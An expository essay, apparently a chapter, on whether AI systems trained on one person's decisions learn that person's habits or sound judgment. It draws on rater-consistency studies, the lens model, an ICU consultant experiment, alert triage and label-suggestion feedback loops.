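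Self-agreement also shows how much of the disagreement between two people is stable. Suppose operator A would escalate an alert with probability p, and operator B with probability q. Their average self-agreement rate exceeds their rate of agreement with each other by exactly (p − q)². If A would escalate on 90% of occasions and B on 50%, their self-agreement averages 66% and they agree with each other 50% of the time, a gap of 0.4², or 16 percentage points. If the gap is close to zero on every case, it hardly matters which of the two a system learns from.

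### Repeat ratings in triage and diagnosis

In *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana* (Gyedu, Agbedinu and colleagues, 2016), 59 medical students and 43 junior doctors sorted 25 written emergencies into four levels of urgency. A week later, ten people from each group rated ten of the cases again. The students gave the same level as before 77% of the time and the doctors 74%. Between different trainees, kappa was only 0.28 to 0.29, which works out to raw agreement of about 47%.

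Two trainees therefore disagreed on roughly 53% of ratings, while a trainee disagreed with their own earlier rating about 25% of the time. By the formula above, a little over half of the disagreement between trainees came from stable differences, which a system trained on one trainee's ratings could learn. The trainees repeated their ratings after only a week, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

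The trainees agreed with their own earlier ratings much more often than with an expert panel, which they matched on about 54% of ratings. They gave the top level to fewer than half of the patients whom the panel considered emergencies. None of them had been trained in the triage scale. Gyedu and colleagues cite a self-agreement of 87% among nurses in Pakistan who had taken a one-hour course, but the uncertainty interval runs from 67% to 100%.

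In *How reliable is emergency department triage?*, 12 nurses rated the same five cases twice over six weeks, and only four gave all five cases the same level again. That is the result we would expect if each nurse had an 80% chance of repeating each rating, because the chance of repeating all five would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. An 80% rate would be well above the 57% among the assessors who rated software flaws nine months apart.

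Pathologists also usually agree with themselves more than with each other. The review *Liver biopsy for assessment of chronic liver diseases* describes a study in which four pathologists scored samples from patients with hepatitis. Average kappa was 0.77 between two scorings by the same pathologist and 0.58 between different pathologists.

There is at least one exception. In *Inter-observer and intra-observer variability in immunohistochemical detection of endometrial stromal plasmacytes*, observers looked for signs of inflammation in the lining of the womb. With conventional staining, they agreed more with each other (weighted kappa 0.69 to 0.77) than with their own earlier readings (0.48 to 0.66). That shouldn't happen if nothing changes between rounds, so either the result is due to chance or the observers all changed how they read the slides. With a stain that makes the relevant cells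 easier to see, weighted kappa was above 0.93 both between observers and for the same observer, so much of the inconsistency came from the staining method rather than the observers.

### Estimating a rater's stable opinion

Researchers can also use repeat ratings to correct the labels they score a system against. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines a rater's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and without remembering earlier answers. The method estimates how many people hold each primary label, then scores a classifier against those people's labels instead of the majority vote.

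They demonstrated it on 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. The data contained about 100,000 repeat ratings, in which a person saw the same comment again. The method has four steps:

1. **Measure self-disagreement.** Gordon and colleagues sorted the comments into 20 bands by how the votes had divided. In the band that includes comments with 60% of votes for "toxic", people contradicted themselves in 29.1% of repeat ratings.
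2. **Estimate how often a label is a slip.** Let f be the chance that a person gives the label that isn't their primary one. Two ratings differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the self-disagreement rate is r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2, which is about 0.18 here.
3. **Remove the slips from the vote.** If a share v of the votes is for "toxic", the estimated share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is (v − f) / (1 − 2f). A vote of 60 to 40 becomes about 65 to 35.
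4. **Score the classifier again.** The method draws ten labels for each comment in the corrected proportions and compares the classifier's answer with each of them. A classifier that calls this comment toxic now gets about 65% of the credit instead of all of it.

The table shows results for a neural network of a type that was popular in a public competition on these comments. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic comments that the system flags. ROC AUC is the probability that the system ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

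| | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, scored against majority labels | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.973 |
| Classifier, scored against primary labels | 0.514 | 0.499 | 0.726 |
| System that always gives the majority label, scored against primary labels | 0.774 | 0.494 | 0.734 |

The classifier is old, and its scores don't show how well current systems perform. But its score fell from 0.973 to 0.726 entirely because the labels changed, so a newer system scored against the majority vote could also appear better than it is.

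Most of the disagreement in these data seems to be stable. The system that always gives the majority label had an ROC AUC of 0.697 against the individual labels, and removing the slips raised it only to 0.734. On a set of web pages rated for adult content, removing slips raised that system's accuracy from 79.1% to 79.5%.

A classifier could exceed the scores in the last row, although Gordon and colleagues describe them as the highest that any classifier could reach. Their description is true of accuracy but not of the measures in the table. The real classifier's recall was already slightly higher than 0.494, and a system that flags every comment has a recall of 1. A system could also get a higher ROC AUC if it ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic, instead of only answering yes or no.

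The correction is also incomplete. For 577 comments, at least one annotator had given three or more ratings, so Gordon and colleagues treated that person's most common answer as the true primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap in accuracy between ordinary labels and true primary labels on these comments, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC.

The highest agreement an AI can reach with a single rater also depends on how the rater's slips are spread over the cases. If a rater repeats 82% of yes-or-no decisions, the limit is 90% when slips are equally likely on every case, but only 82% when the rater is perfectly consistent on 64% of cases and picks yes or no at random on the rest. A developer therefore needs repeat ratings on both easy and difficult cases.

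### Replacing a judge with a formula

Psychologists were building statistical models of individual experts by the 1960s. The usual method is to give an expert many cases described by numbers, collect the expert's ratings, and find the weighted sum of the numbers that best predicts those ratings. The formula then rates new cases in the expert's place. Researchers call this bootstrapping. The formula is based only on the expert's ratings, without data on outcomes, but it always gives the same case the same rating.

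In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether such formulas are more accurate than the experts they are modeled on. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. The patients had clear diagnoses, about half of psychosis and the rest of neurosis, so Goldberg could check the accuracy of both the psychologists and the formulas.

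For 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%), the formula was more accurate than the person. None of the other four was noticeably better than their formula. The formulas also did well on patients they hadn't learned from:

| Profiles used to fit each formula | Comparisons in which the formula was more accurate on the remaining profiles |
|---|---|
| 430 | 86% |
| 123 | 79% |
| 86 | 72% |

The improvement was consistent but small. The typical psychologist's ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.28, and the typical formula's at 0.31. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46. Making the psychologists consistent therefore improved accuracy much less than weighting the 11 scores correctly would have.

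### The lens model

The lens model, which Goldberg used to explain these results, separates a judge's consistency from the quality of the judge's policy, meaning the weights the judge gives to different pieces of information. It involves two formulas that use the same information, one fitted to the judge's ratings and the other to the outcomes:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- **rₐ** is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the outcomes.
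- **G** is the policy match, the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if the judge weighs the information in the best proportions.
- **Rₑ** is the predictability of the outcomes, the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them.
- **Rₛ** is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula fitted to them.
- **C** is unmodelled knowledge. It is the correlation between the parts of the ratings and the outcomes that the two formulas leave unexplained.

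The accuracy of the judge's formula is G × Rₑ. Suppose the predictability of the outcomes is 0.7, the judge's consistency is 0.8, and C is 0 because the judge has no unmodelled knowledge.

| Policy match | Judge's accuracy | Formula's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50 | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

In both rows the formula is 25% more accurate than the judge because it removes the inconsistency. But it keeps the judge's policy, including any mistakes. The formula for the judge with the poor policy is perfectly consistent but much less accurate than the inconsistent judge with the good policy. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a formula combining several judges will also keep a misconception they all share.

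Researchers call Rₛ consistency, but it differs from self-agreement because a judge who always follows a complicated rule will also have a low Rₛ if a weighted sum can't express the rule. Repeat ratings can distinguish this judge from an inconsistent one. At an Rₛ of 0.8, the formula explains 0.8², or 64%, of the variance in the judge's ratings. If the judge's repeat ratings correlate at 0.64, the remaining 36% is occasion noise, and the formula captures all of the judge's stable judgment. If they correlate at 0.90, another 26% of the variance is stable judgment that the formula leaves out, which could be skill or idiosyncrasy.

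When C isn't zero, the judge can be more accurate than the formula. In the first row of the example, this would require C to be above 0.29. In Goldberg's data, C was 0.08 for the typical psychologist. Unmodelled knowledge raised that psychologist's accuracy by about 0.05 and inconsistency lowered it by about 0.07, so the formula was slightly more accurate.

### How often formulas do better

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper published as an article in 2008, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55 and the formulas' was 0.64. The formulas' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable and judges less consistent, and smaller when judges were more experienced or had to find the relevant information themselves instead of reading it from a list.

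These averages probably make the formulas look more accurate than they are. About 80% of the tasks were laboratory experiments, many with only two or three pieces of information. When a paper on one of these experiments didn't report C, Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero. They also calculated the formulas' accuracy from the lens model instead of testing the formulas on new cases as Goldberg had.

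Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, selected tasks that resemble real decisions and excluded studies in which judges were told how accurate they had been. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, linear models of the judges correlated with the outcomes more strongly than the judges did, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, and the interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10.

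The difference between experts and novices is uncertain. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error, using a slightly smaller set of tasks, the gains rose to 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices, which reversed the order. Few of the studies gave experts and novices the same tasks. Two of the largest gains for novices, 0.73 and 0.67, come from one study of eight students, for which an earlier review had reported a gain of 0.08.

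Kaufmann and Wittmann count ten tasks in which formulas were no better than the judges. In their table of results, which rounds to two decimal places, the formulas are ahead in 35 tasks, level in 6 and behind in 11. These are some of the tasks in which experts did at least as well:

| Experts | Task | Formula's accuracy minus experts' |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Estimating IQ from an inkblot test | −0.17 and −0.14 |
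| Insurance managers | Predicting which sales staff would succeed | −0.08 |
| Polygraph examiners | Judging who had lied about a theft | −0.06 |
| Family doctors | Deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant | −0.05 |
| Weather forecasters (two experts and two students) | Forecasting temperature and rain, four tasks | 0.00 |

The formulas may have tied with the weather forecasters because the forecasters were already so consistent that there was little noise to remove. In the inkblot study, students also did better than their formulas, by 0.19, so the clinicians' training can't be the whole explanation. The formulas may have left out something useful in the test results that even beginners noticed. But the study was small, with ten clinicians and five students judging 30 profiles.

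A recent experiment also found a modest benefit. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 people in the United States to estimate the average high temperature in three cities for each month of the year. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city. For people who had no other help, the average error was about 16°F, and replacing their estimates with the curve reduced it by 0.75°F. The benefit was largest for cities in the Southern Hemisphere, with no clear benefit for American cities, which people found easiest.

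Fitting a curve to a person's estimates of monthly temperatures can smooth out an odd guess for one month, but it can't correct a wrong idea about the seasons. If the person thinks July is the hottest month in Sydney, the curve will also peak around July.

### Knowledge that a formula leaves out

The main objection to replacing an expert with a formula is that experts know when the usual rules don't apply. Suppose a formula adds up a child's temperature, pulse and breathing rate, weighting each as a nurse usually does. The nurse might send a child with a mild fever straight to a doctor because of a rash that suggests meningitis. If the formula leaves out rashes, the child will wait. Even if it includes them, a weighted sum can't express a rule such as "a rash matters much more when there is also a fever".

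One reply is that C measures this kind of knowledge and is usually small, with an average of 0.05 in Karelaia and Hogarth's analysis. Experts may also overestimate how much their judgments depend on complicated rules. The psychologist Paul Meehl chose the task that Goldberg analyzed because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern of a whole profile, which a weighted sum should miss. The formulas were still slightly more accurate than the clinicians.

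Goldberg also describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to rate objects by size, shape and color. Yntema and Torgerson deliberately chose a correct rule that was not a weighted sum. One person's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with the correct answers, while a weighted sum fitted to that person's ratings had a correlation of 0.89. A simple formula can approximate a complicated rule so well that removing the noise in a person's ratings adds more accuracy than the simplification loses.

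This reply is weaker for experts. Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's averages into the lens model gives a rough estimate of what a formula gains and loses:

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average C | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy gained by removing inconsistency | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy lost with unmodelled knowledge | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Formula's net advantage | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The net figures are close to the 0.12 and 0.03 that Kaufmann and Wittmann found before correcting for measurement error. For experts, the knowledge that the model leaves out is worth almost as much as the model's consistency, so an expert with slightly more of that knowledge would be a better choice than the model.

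An average correlation can also hide rare but serious errors. If one child in 1,000 has the dangerous rash, missing every case would hardly change a formula's correlation with outcomes, but children could die. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that the lens model treats errors in both directions as equally bad, which may not suit real decisions.

A possible compromise is to use the formula for most cases and let the expert overrule it. The temperature experiment gives some evidence on this, although its model was of American cities, not of the participants' own judgment. Half of the participants saw the model's temperatures for an American city of their choice before making their own estimates. When the target city was also American, their adjustments made the predictions worse. For cities in the Southern Hemisphere, where the model was badly wrong, adjustments made little difference on average,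 but the 10% of participants who knew most about weather greatly reduced the error, presumably because they knew to reverse the seasons.

A more flexible model, such as a machine-learning system trained on one expert's past decisions, could learn some of the exceptions. But a nurse who sees the dangerous rash twice a year will leave very few examples, and the model would have to distinguish them from the nurse's occasional slips.

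## Training experiments on one person's decisions

A system trained on one person's decisions should match that person better, and other people worse, than a system that has learned only the judgment they all share. To test this, researchers need to train separate systems on different people's decisions about the same cases. An experiment in intensive care did this with eleven senior doctors.

### Eleven consultants, eleven models

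Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, used ratings by eleven consultants at a hospital in Glasgow. Each consultant had rated the same 60 hourly patient records, a random selection from about 80,000. A record contained six numbers: the doses of two drugs that support the circulation (adrenaline and noradrenaline), the share of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, the oxygen saturation of the blood, the average blood pressure and the heart rate. Sylolypavan and colleagues describe the five labels roughly as follows:

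- **A:** normal readings without drugs such as adrenaline, and little extra oxygen or fluid
- **B:** nearly normal readings with a low level of support
- **C:** more stable than D, or equally stable with less support
- **D:** more stable than E, but probably on considerable support
- **E:** extreme readings, and probably a high level of support

The definitions of levels C and D mostly compare a patient with the next level, so they leave a lot to the consultant's judgment. One patient had a saturation of 98%, an average blood pressure of 70 and a pulse of 56, while breathing 30% oxygen and receiving noradrenaline. One consultant chose C, but a colleague who worried less about the noradrenaline could have chosen B.

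Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate model on each consultant's 60 labels. They mainly used random forests, which combine many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the six numbers. The records and the method were the same for every model, so any systematic differences between the models had to come from the consultants' labels.

The researchers tested each model by repeatedly training it on four fifths of the records its consultant had labelled and having it predict the labels for the rest. The predictions matched the consultant's own labels for 50% to 77% of the records, depending on the consultant.

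All eleven models then rated 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. Fleiss' kappa for all eleven was 0.236, compared with 0.383 on the Glasgow records. It is unclear from the paper whether the Glasgow figure compares the consultants or their models, but in either case the disagreement persisted at the new hospital. Three other learning methods gave similar results, so the choice of random forests doesn't explain the disagreement.

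### Habits that carried over

The models trained on the decisions of consultants 2 and 8 were among the best at predicting their own consultants, but the kappa between the two models was only 0.27. The two consultants had used the scale very differently, and their models did too.

| | Consultant 2 | Consultant 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow records the consultant labeled C | 2 of 60 (3.3%) | 22 of 60 (36.7%) |
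| Bern records the model labeled C | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| Glasgow records the consultant labeled E | 6 of 60 (10.0%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Bern records the model labeled E | 11.2% | 1.5% |

Consultant 8 almost never used E, the most severe label, and neither did the model, although half of the 2,600 Bern records came from the last hour of a patient's life. The model gave an E to 1.5% of the records, or about 39, so it can have given one to at most 3% of the 1,300 dying patients. If a hospital had used this model to raise an alarm at level E, the alarm would rarely have gone off for dying patients, because the model reproduced one doctor's tendency to avoid E.

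The models also seem to have learned pattern differences. When deciding whether a patient was an A, the model of consultant 4 relied most on the noradrenaline dose, the model of consultant 2 on the share of oxygen, and the model of consultant 10 on a balance of both. These differences are less certain than those in strictness. Very ill patients often need both drugs and oxygen, and with so few records, a small change in the labels could make a model rely on one number instead of the other.

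### Discharge and death

The Bern records also included patient outcomes. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Sylolypavan and colleagues counted an A as correct for the first group and an E as correct for the second. Fleiss' kappa among the eleven models was 0.174 for the discharged patients and 0.267 for those who died. They conclude that the consultants agree more about mortality than about discharge, but the consultants never saw these patients. The kappas measure agreement among the models, several of which had hardly any examples of E to learn from.

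The models scored low when compared with patient outcomes. Consultant 1's model gave an A to 337 of the discharged patients and an E to 229 of those who died, so it was right about 22% of the time. Giving every patient an A would have been right 50% of the time. The models did worse because they often gave a B, C or D, which always counted as wrong.

This scoring rule is harsh, because the consultants had rated how ill a patient was, not whether the patient would leave or die within the hour. Most patients who leave intensive care alive go to an ordinary ward, and a patient on a little oxygen could reasonably be rated B and still be ready to leave. So the 22% is weak evidence that either consultant 1 or the model had poor judgment.

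A second experiment used a less strict "neutral" rule. Models built from single decision trees rated each of 1,064 patients at five hourly points, and the researchers converted the letter ratings to numbers from 1 to 5 and took a weighted average. An average of 3 or less counted as a prediction of discharge, and 4 or more as a prediction of death. All the models scored better than under the strict rule, and Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.294 for discharged patients and 0.579 for those who died. Much of the earlier disagreement about dying patients was probably between neighboring labels such as D and E, which often led to the same prediction under the neutral rule.

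### Majority voting and learnability

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tried combining the consultants' labels. A model trained on the majority vote of all eleven classified 25.4% of the Bern records correctly. Another model, trained on the majority vote of only those consultants whose models had matched them on more than 70% of the Glasgow records, classified 43.8% correctly, better than almost all the individual models. The researchers use the term "learnability" for how well a model can reproduce a consultant's labels, and recommend checking it before combining experts' labels.

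The idea is reasonable, because a consultant who labels at random will be hard to predict. But learnability measures how well a model can predict a person, not how good that person's judgment is. A consultant who gave every patient the same label would be perfectly predictable, while one who followed a subtle and correct rule could have labels that a model can't learn from 60 examples.

The improvement from 25.4% to 43.8% may also come mostly from the strict scoring rule, which rewards any model that often chooses A or E. The models of Consultants 2 and 4, whose labels were both highly learnable, were also the ones that most often gave discharged patients an A. Even the improved model scored below the 50% that a model would get by always choosing A. Under the neutral rule, the selected vote did only slightly better than the full one.

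Across the eleven models, the correlation between learnability and accuracy was 0.51 on the single records, 0.64 on the five-hour records under the strict rule, but −0.51 on the same five-hour records under the neutral rule. With eleven models, a correlation of 0.51 in either direction could easily be chance. These results don't support choosing whom to learn from by learnability alone.

### What 60 records leave open

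The experiment shows that models trained on different consultants make different decisions about new patients, but not how much of that difference comes from the consultants' lasting habits. None of the consultants rated the records twice, so we don't know how much two models of the same consultant would have disagreed.

That disagreement could be large. The trainees in Ghana who rated written emergencies twice gave the same level both times in about three quarters of cases. If the consultants were equally consistent, each consultant would change about 15 of their 60 labels the second time, and a model trained on the new labels could differ noticeably from the first. Some of the disagreement between the eleven models would then come from occasion noise, which matters more in a small training set because fewer examples average it out.

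The scores are also imprecise. A match rate of 70% on 60 records has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so some consultants may have passed or missed the 70% threshold by chance. Sylolypavan and colleagues call for a larger study and plan to include repeated cases.

Each model's predictions on held-out records could also be scored against the other ten consultants without any new labeling, because all eleven had labeled the same Glasgow records. Sylolypavan and colleagues scored each model only against the consultant it had learned from because they wanted to measure learnability. If the models agreed clearly more with their own consultants than with the others, that would be direct evidence that they had learned those consultants' individual habits.

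### Networks that matched the wrong radiologist

Matsoukas, Bou I Hernandez and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Adding Seemingly Uninformative Labels Helps in Low Data Regimes*, training neural networks to outline tumors in breast X-rays from the CSAW-S data set. One radiologist, Expert 1, marked the cancer in all 312 images used for training and validation. Three radiologists, including Expert 1, marked 26 test images from 23 other patients.

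Matsoukas and colleagues scored each outline by its overlap with a radiologist's, meaning the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. The radiologists' overlap with each other was about 0.67. They expected training on Expert 1's labels to bias the networks toward Expert 1, but the networks' outlines overlapped more with Expert 3's.

The networks may have learned only the judgment that radiologists share. They had few training images, and they overlapped with the experts much less than the experts overlapped with each other. In the earlier variance example, a model of the shared judgment correlates at 0.75 with operator A, but would correlate at 0.91 with a colleague whose pattern and noise had a combined variance of 10 instead of 40. A system can therefore match a typical, consistent colleague better than it matches the person who trained it. An ideal model of A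 would still correlate more with A (0.88) than with the colleague (0.77), so the result suggests that the networks were far from ideal models of Expert 1.

Another explanation is that some radiologists consistently mark larger areas than others. Suppose a network outlines an area of 200 pixels. If Expert 1 marks 100 pixels inside it and Expert 3 marks 160, the overlap is 0.50 with Expert 1 and 0.80 with Expert 3, even if both put the tumor in the same place. With 26 images, a few unusual cases could also have produced the result. Radiologists sometimes disagreed about whether an image contained a tumor.

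Matsoukas and colleagues also trained networks with extra labels of ordinary anatomy, such as skin and muscle, made by people without medical training. These networks agreed more closely with all three radiologists, and the improvement was larger for Experts 2 and 3 than for Expert 1. The extra labels contained nothing about Expert 1's view of tumors, so it makes sense that they mainly helped with what the radiologists had in common.

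### When the same person writes the case and the answer

A system can also learn to recognize who wrote an example. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three collections of language exercises written by paid online workers. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model, with and without a code identifying each exercise's writer.

| Collection | Examples | Workers | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
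|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, but the gains on the other two datasets are statistically significant. The model could often identify workers from their writing alone, especially those who had written many examples.

Geva and colleagues then tested the model on workers whose examples it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on an equally large random selection of examples. On the other two collections, accuracy was lower for some groups of workers and higher for others.

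To test whether new workers had just written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific worker's examples from the test set into the training set. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the worker's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points. If the questions had just been hard, a few examples of the worker's style shouldn't have helped that much.

These results don't show that models copy people's judgment, because the workers wrote the exercises as well as the answers. If a worker tends to make the right answer the longest, a model can use that pattern without learning anything about how the worker judges other people's questions. The eleven consultants, by contrast, all labeled the same numbers, and none of them had written the records.

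Triage is often closer to the online workers' situation. A nurse writes the notes and chooses the level, perhaps adding "looks unwell" after deciding that a patient is urgent. A system trained on that nurse's files could learn to rely on the phrase instead of the medical signs. It would then match the nurse well on the nurse's own new files but do worse on a colleague's. Testing it on notes written by someone else would reveal the problem.

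### Predicting what a user will permit

Some recent systems learn from people's decisions in order to make similar ones for them. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* tests a system that predicts whether a user will let an AI agent share a piece of personal data, such as a passport number. About 200 participants responded to imaginary requests by choosing to share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always.

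The system combined a language model, which saw the user's earlier decisions, with a method that finds users who have made similar choices. It had to predict 7,563 decisions by 181 people.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always predict "share") | 69.3% |
| The user's background and attitudes, but no past decisions | 66.9% |
| The same, plus decisions on one to four earlier tasks | 77.7% |
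| Similar users only | 83.3% |
| The user's own history only | 84.4% |
| Own history and similar users | 85.1% |

The figure in the first row can be calculated from the published counts, because 5,244 of the decisions were to share. Without any past decisions, the system was less accurate than always guessing the same answer, but a few were enough to make it useful. When it made predictions only for the quarter or so of requests where it was most confident, its accuracy was 94.4%.

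The values in the last three rows are similar. Many preferences were common among participants, so a system could predict them without learning much about what was unique to the user. The system worked less well for people whose choices varied. Its accuracy was 49% for one user who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. The system tended to follow similar users' choices even when they pointed to the wrong answer.

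These scores cover only the easier part of the task, because the researchers left out decisions to share or refuse just once. Participants chose "always" or "never" for less than half of all requests. For the rest, they wanted to be asked again, perhaps because the answer depended on the situation.

The scores also measure only agreement with the user. The researchers had a list of the data each task required, which could have served as a separate standard. By that standard, participants often shared too much. When they mistakenly believed that an agent needed some data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that predicted these users perfectly would repeat this mistake, but the prediction test apparently left out requests for unnecessary data, so it doesn't show whether the actual system would.

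### Imitating a team of security analysts

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system in use at the security company Sophos. The system learns from a whole team, but the way it works shows how a single analyst's habit could become policy.

AACT relies mostly on how analysts handled earlier alerts, and makes little use of an alert's content. It calculates how often analysts chose to investigate similar alerts over the past day, week and month, both for the same customer and for all customers. It also checks how they treated alerts that involved the same user or computer. If analysts have almost always closed a type of alert, AACT will probably close the next one before anybody sees it.

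Over six months of live use, AACT reduced the number of alerts analysts had to review by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. Turcotte and colleagues say this is less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, another alert from the same incident still reached an analyst. AACT missed those two incidents because analysts had labeled earlier alerts incorrectly and it followed those labels.

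One analyst's idiosyncrasy could spread the same way. If one analyst handles most of a customer's alerts and habitually closes a certain type, the closing rate for that type will be high, and the system will start to close those alerts itself. Colleagues who would have escalated them will no longer get the chance. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and trusting a label more when several analysts have independently used it. The second measure would help more against idiosyncrasies, because experienced analysts can have them too.

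### Preferences that change

An operator's decisions can also go out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that keep written notes on each user's preferences. Language models played the users, with deliberately unusual preferences that changed partway through. The table shows how often the agents made the choice the user wanted after they had time to adapt.

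| What the agent could use | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Notes, with questions before acting | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Notes, with corrections after mistakes | 68.3% | 66.9% |
| Notes, questions and corrections | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On the household tasks, an agent that could only ask questions beforehand did worse than one with no notes. Once it had a note about a user's favorite drink, it rarely asked again, so it kept serving that drink after the user's favorite changed. A triage system could fail the same way if a hospital changed its rules and nobody corrected the system's mistakes.

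Matching the user is the right goal when the choice is between two drinks, because the user's preference is the correct answer. But in triage, a nurse's correction may be wrong. A system that adapts quickly to corrections will learn a bad habit as quickly as a good one, and the success rates in this study can't be used to tell the two apart.

### How suggestions change the operator

A system that learns continuously creates a further problem. Its suggestions can influence the operator's decisions, which then become its new training data.

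Suppose an analyst working alone would escalate 60% of alerts of a certain type. A new system, trained on few examples, recommends closing all of these alerts. The analyst accepts half of the recommendations without checking and decides the other half independently. The log will show 0.5 × 60% = 30% of alerts escalated and 70% closed. After training on this log, the system will continue to recommend closing every alert. Its measured agreement with the analyst will be 70%, although it would match only 40% of the decisions the analyst would have made alone.

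If the system had started by recommending escalation, 80% of the decisions in the log would be escalations (50% + 30%). The same analyst could therefore end up with either of two opposite systems, depending on the first recommendations, and either one would seem to agree well with the analyst.

In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured how suggestions affect people's labels. They had 21 students, in three groups of seven, label tweets about pandemic measures as supportive, critical, neutral or unrelated. One group got no suggestions. Another got suggestions from a model trained on experts' labels. The third got the same suggestions in the first round, and in the second round each student got suggestions from a model that was also learning from that student's own labels.

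| | No suggestions | Fixed model | Model that learned from the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among students (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Match with the experts' labels | 71% | 91% | 83% |

The suggestions made the students agree more with each other and with the experts. But these results come from 60 test tweets on which the suggestions were almost always right (97% for the fixed model), probably because the model had trained on many of the same tweets. On tweets it hadn't seen, the model was right only 68% of the time. Students who followed its suggestions on those tweets would also have agreed with each other more, but often on the wrong label. Beck and colleagues found that the students could generally still think critically about the suggestions.

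The students with personal models did no better in the second round than in the first. That group was already behind in the first round, when both groups had the same suggestions, so its lower scores in the last column aren't evidence that personal models do harm.

One student in the third group accepted nearly every suggestion and spent less than a second on each tweet. Beck and colleagues removed this student's labels from the final data. An operator who did this in a live system would feed the model its own output, and the measured agreement would be close to 100%.

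Turcotte and colleagues protect AACT against this loop in two ways. They don't use alerts that the system closed as later training data, and they send human analysts a sample of the alerts it would have closed, with every category represented. The sample provides new human decisions and a way to measure the system's mistakes. The system may still influence these decisions, because analysts normally see its threat score next to an alert. To measure an operator's own judgment, a developer needs some decisions that the operator made before seeing any score or suggestion.

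### A test that separates habit from judgment

To find out whether a system has learned one operator's habits or good judgment, a developer can score it against its trainer, against other operators and against outcomes. The test needs some preparation:

1. Set aside new cases, preferably with notes that the trainer didn't write.
2. Ask the trainer and several other operators to decide each case without seeing the system's answer. Ask the trainer to decide the cases again later, to estimate the ceiling.
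3. Train a comparison system on another operator's decisions about the same training cases, as in the Glasgow study.
4. Adjust both systems to escalate the same number of cases, so that a difference in strictness doesn't hide a difference in which cases they choose.
5. Compare the two systems on all three references.

Without the comparison system, a system that copies its trainer's habits could look good merely because it has no occasion noise. The table shows how to read the results for a system trained on operator A's decisions.

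| Match with A | Match with other operators | Results against outcomes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than the comparison system | Lower | No better, or worse | It learned A's habits |
| Higher | Lower | Better | It learned a skill that A has and the others lack |
| About the same | About the same | About the same | It learned mainly the shared judgment |

If both systems match all the operators well but score poorly against outcomes, the operators probably make the same mistakes. Adding more operators from the same team wouldn't reveal this.

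The fourth step can change the conclusion. Suppose analyst A closes every alert in which a firewall blocked contact with an attacker's server, while colleagues escalate them. Among 1,000 test alerts, 100 are of this type, and 30 of those come from infected computers. A's system closes all 100, the comparison system escalates them, and the two treat the other 900 alerts alike. A's system is correct on 70 of the 100 and the comparison system on 30, so A's habit looks like good judgment. But A's system has escalated 100 fewer alerts. If it has to escalate 100 more from the other 900, and only 5 of those are real infections, it finds 25 fewer infections than the comparison system for the same number of escalations.

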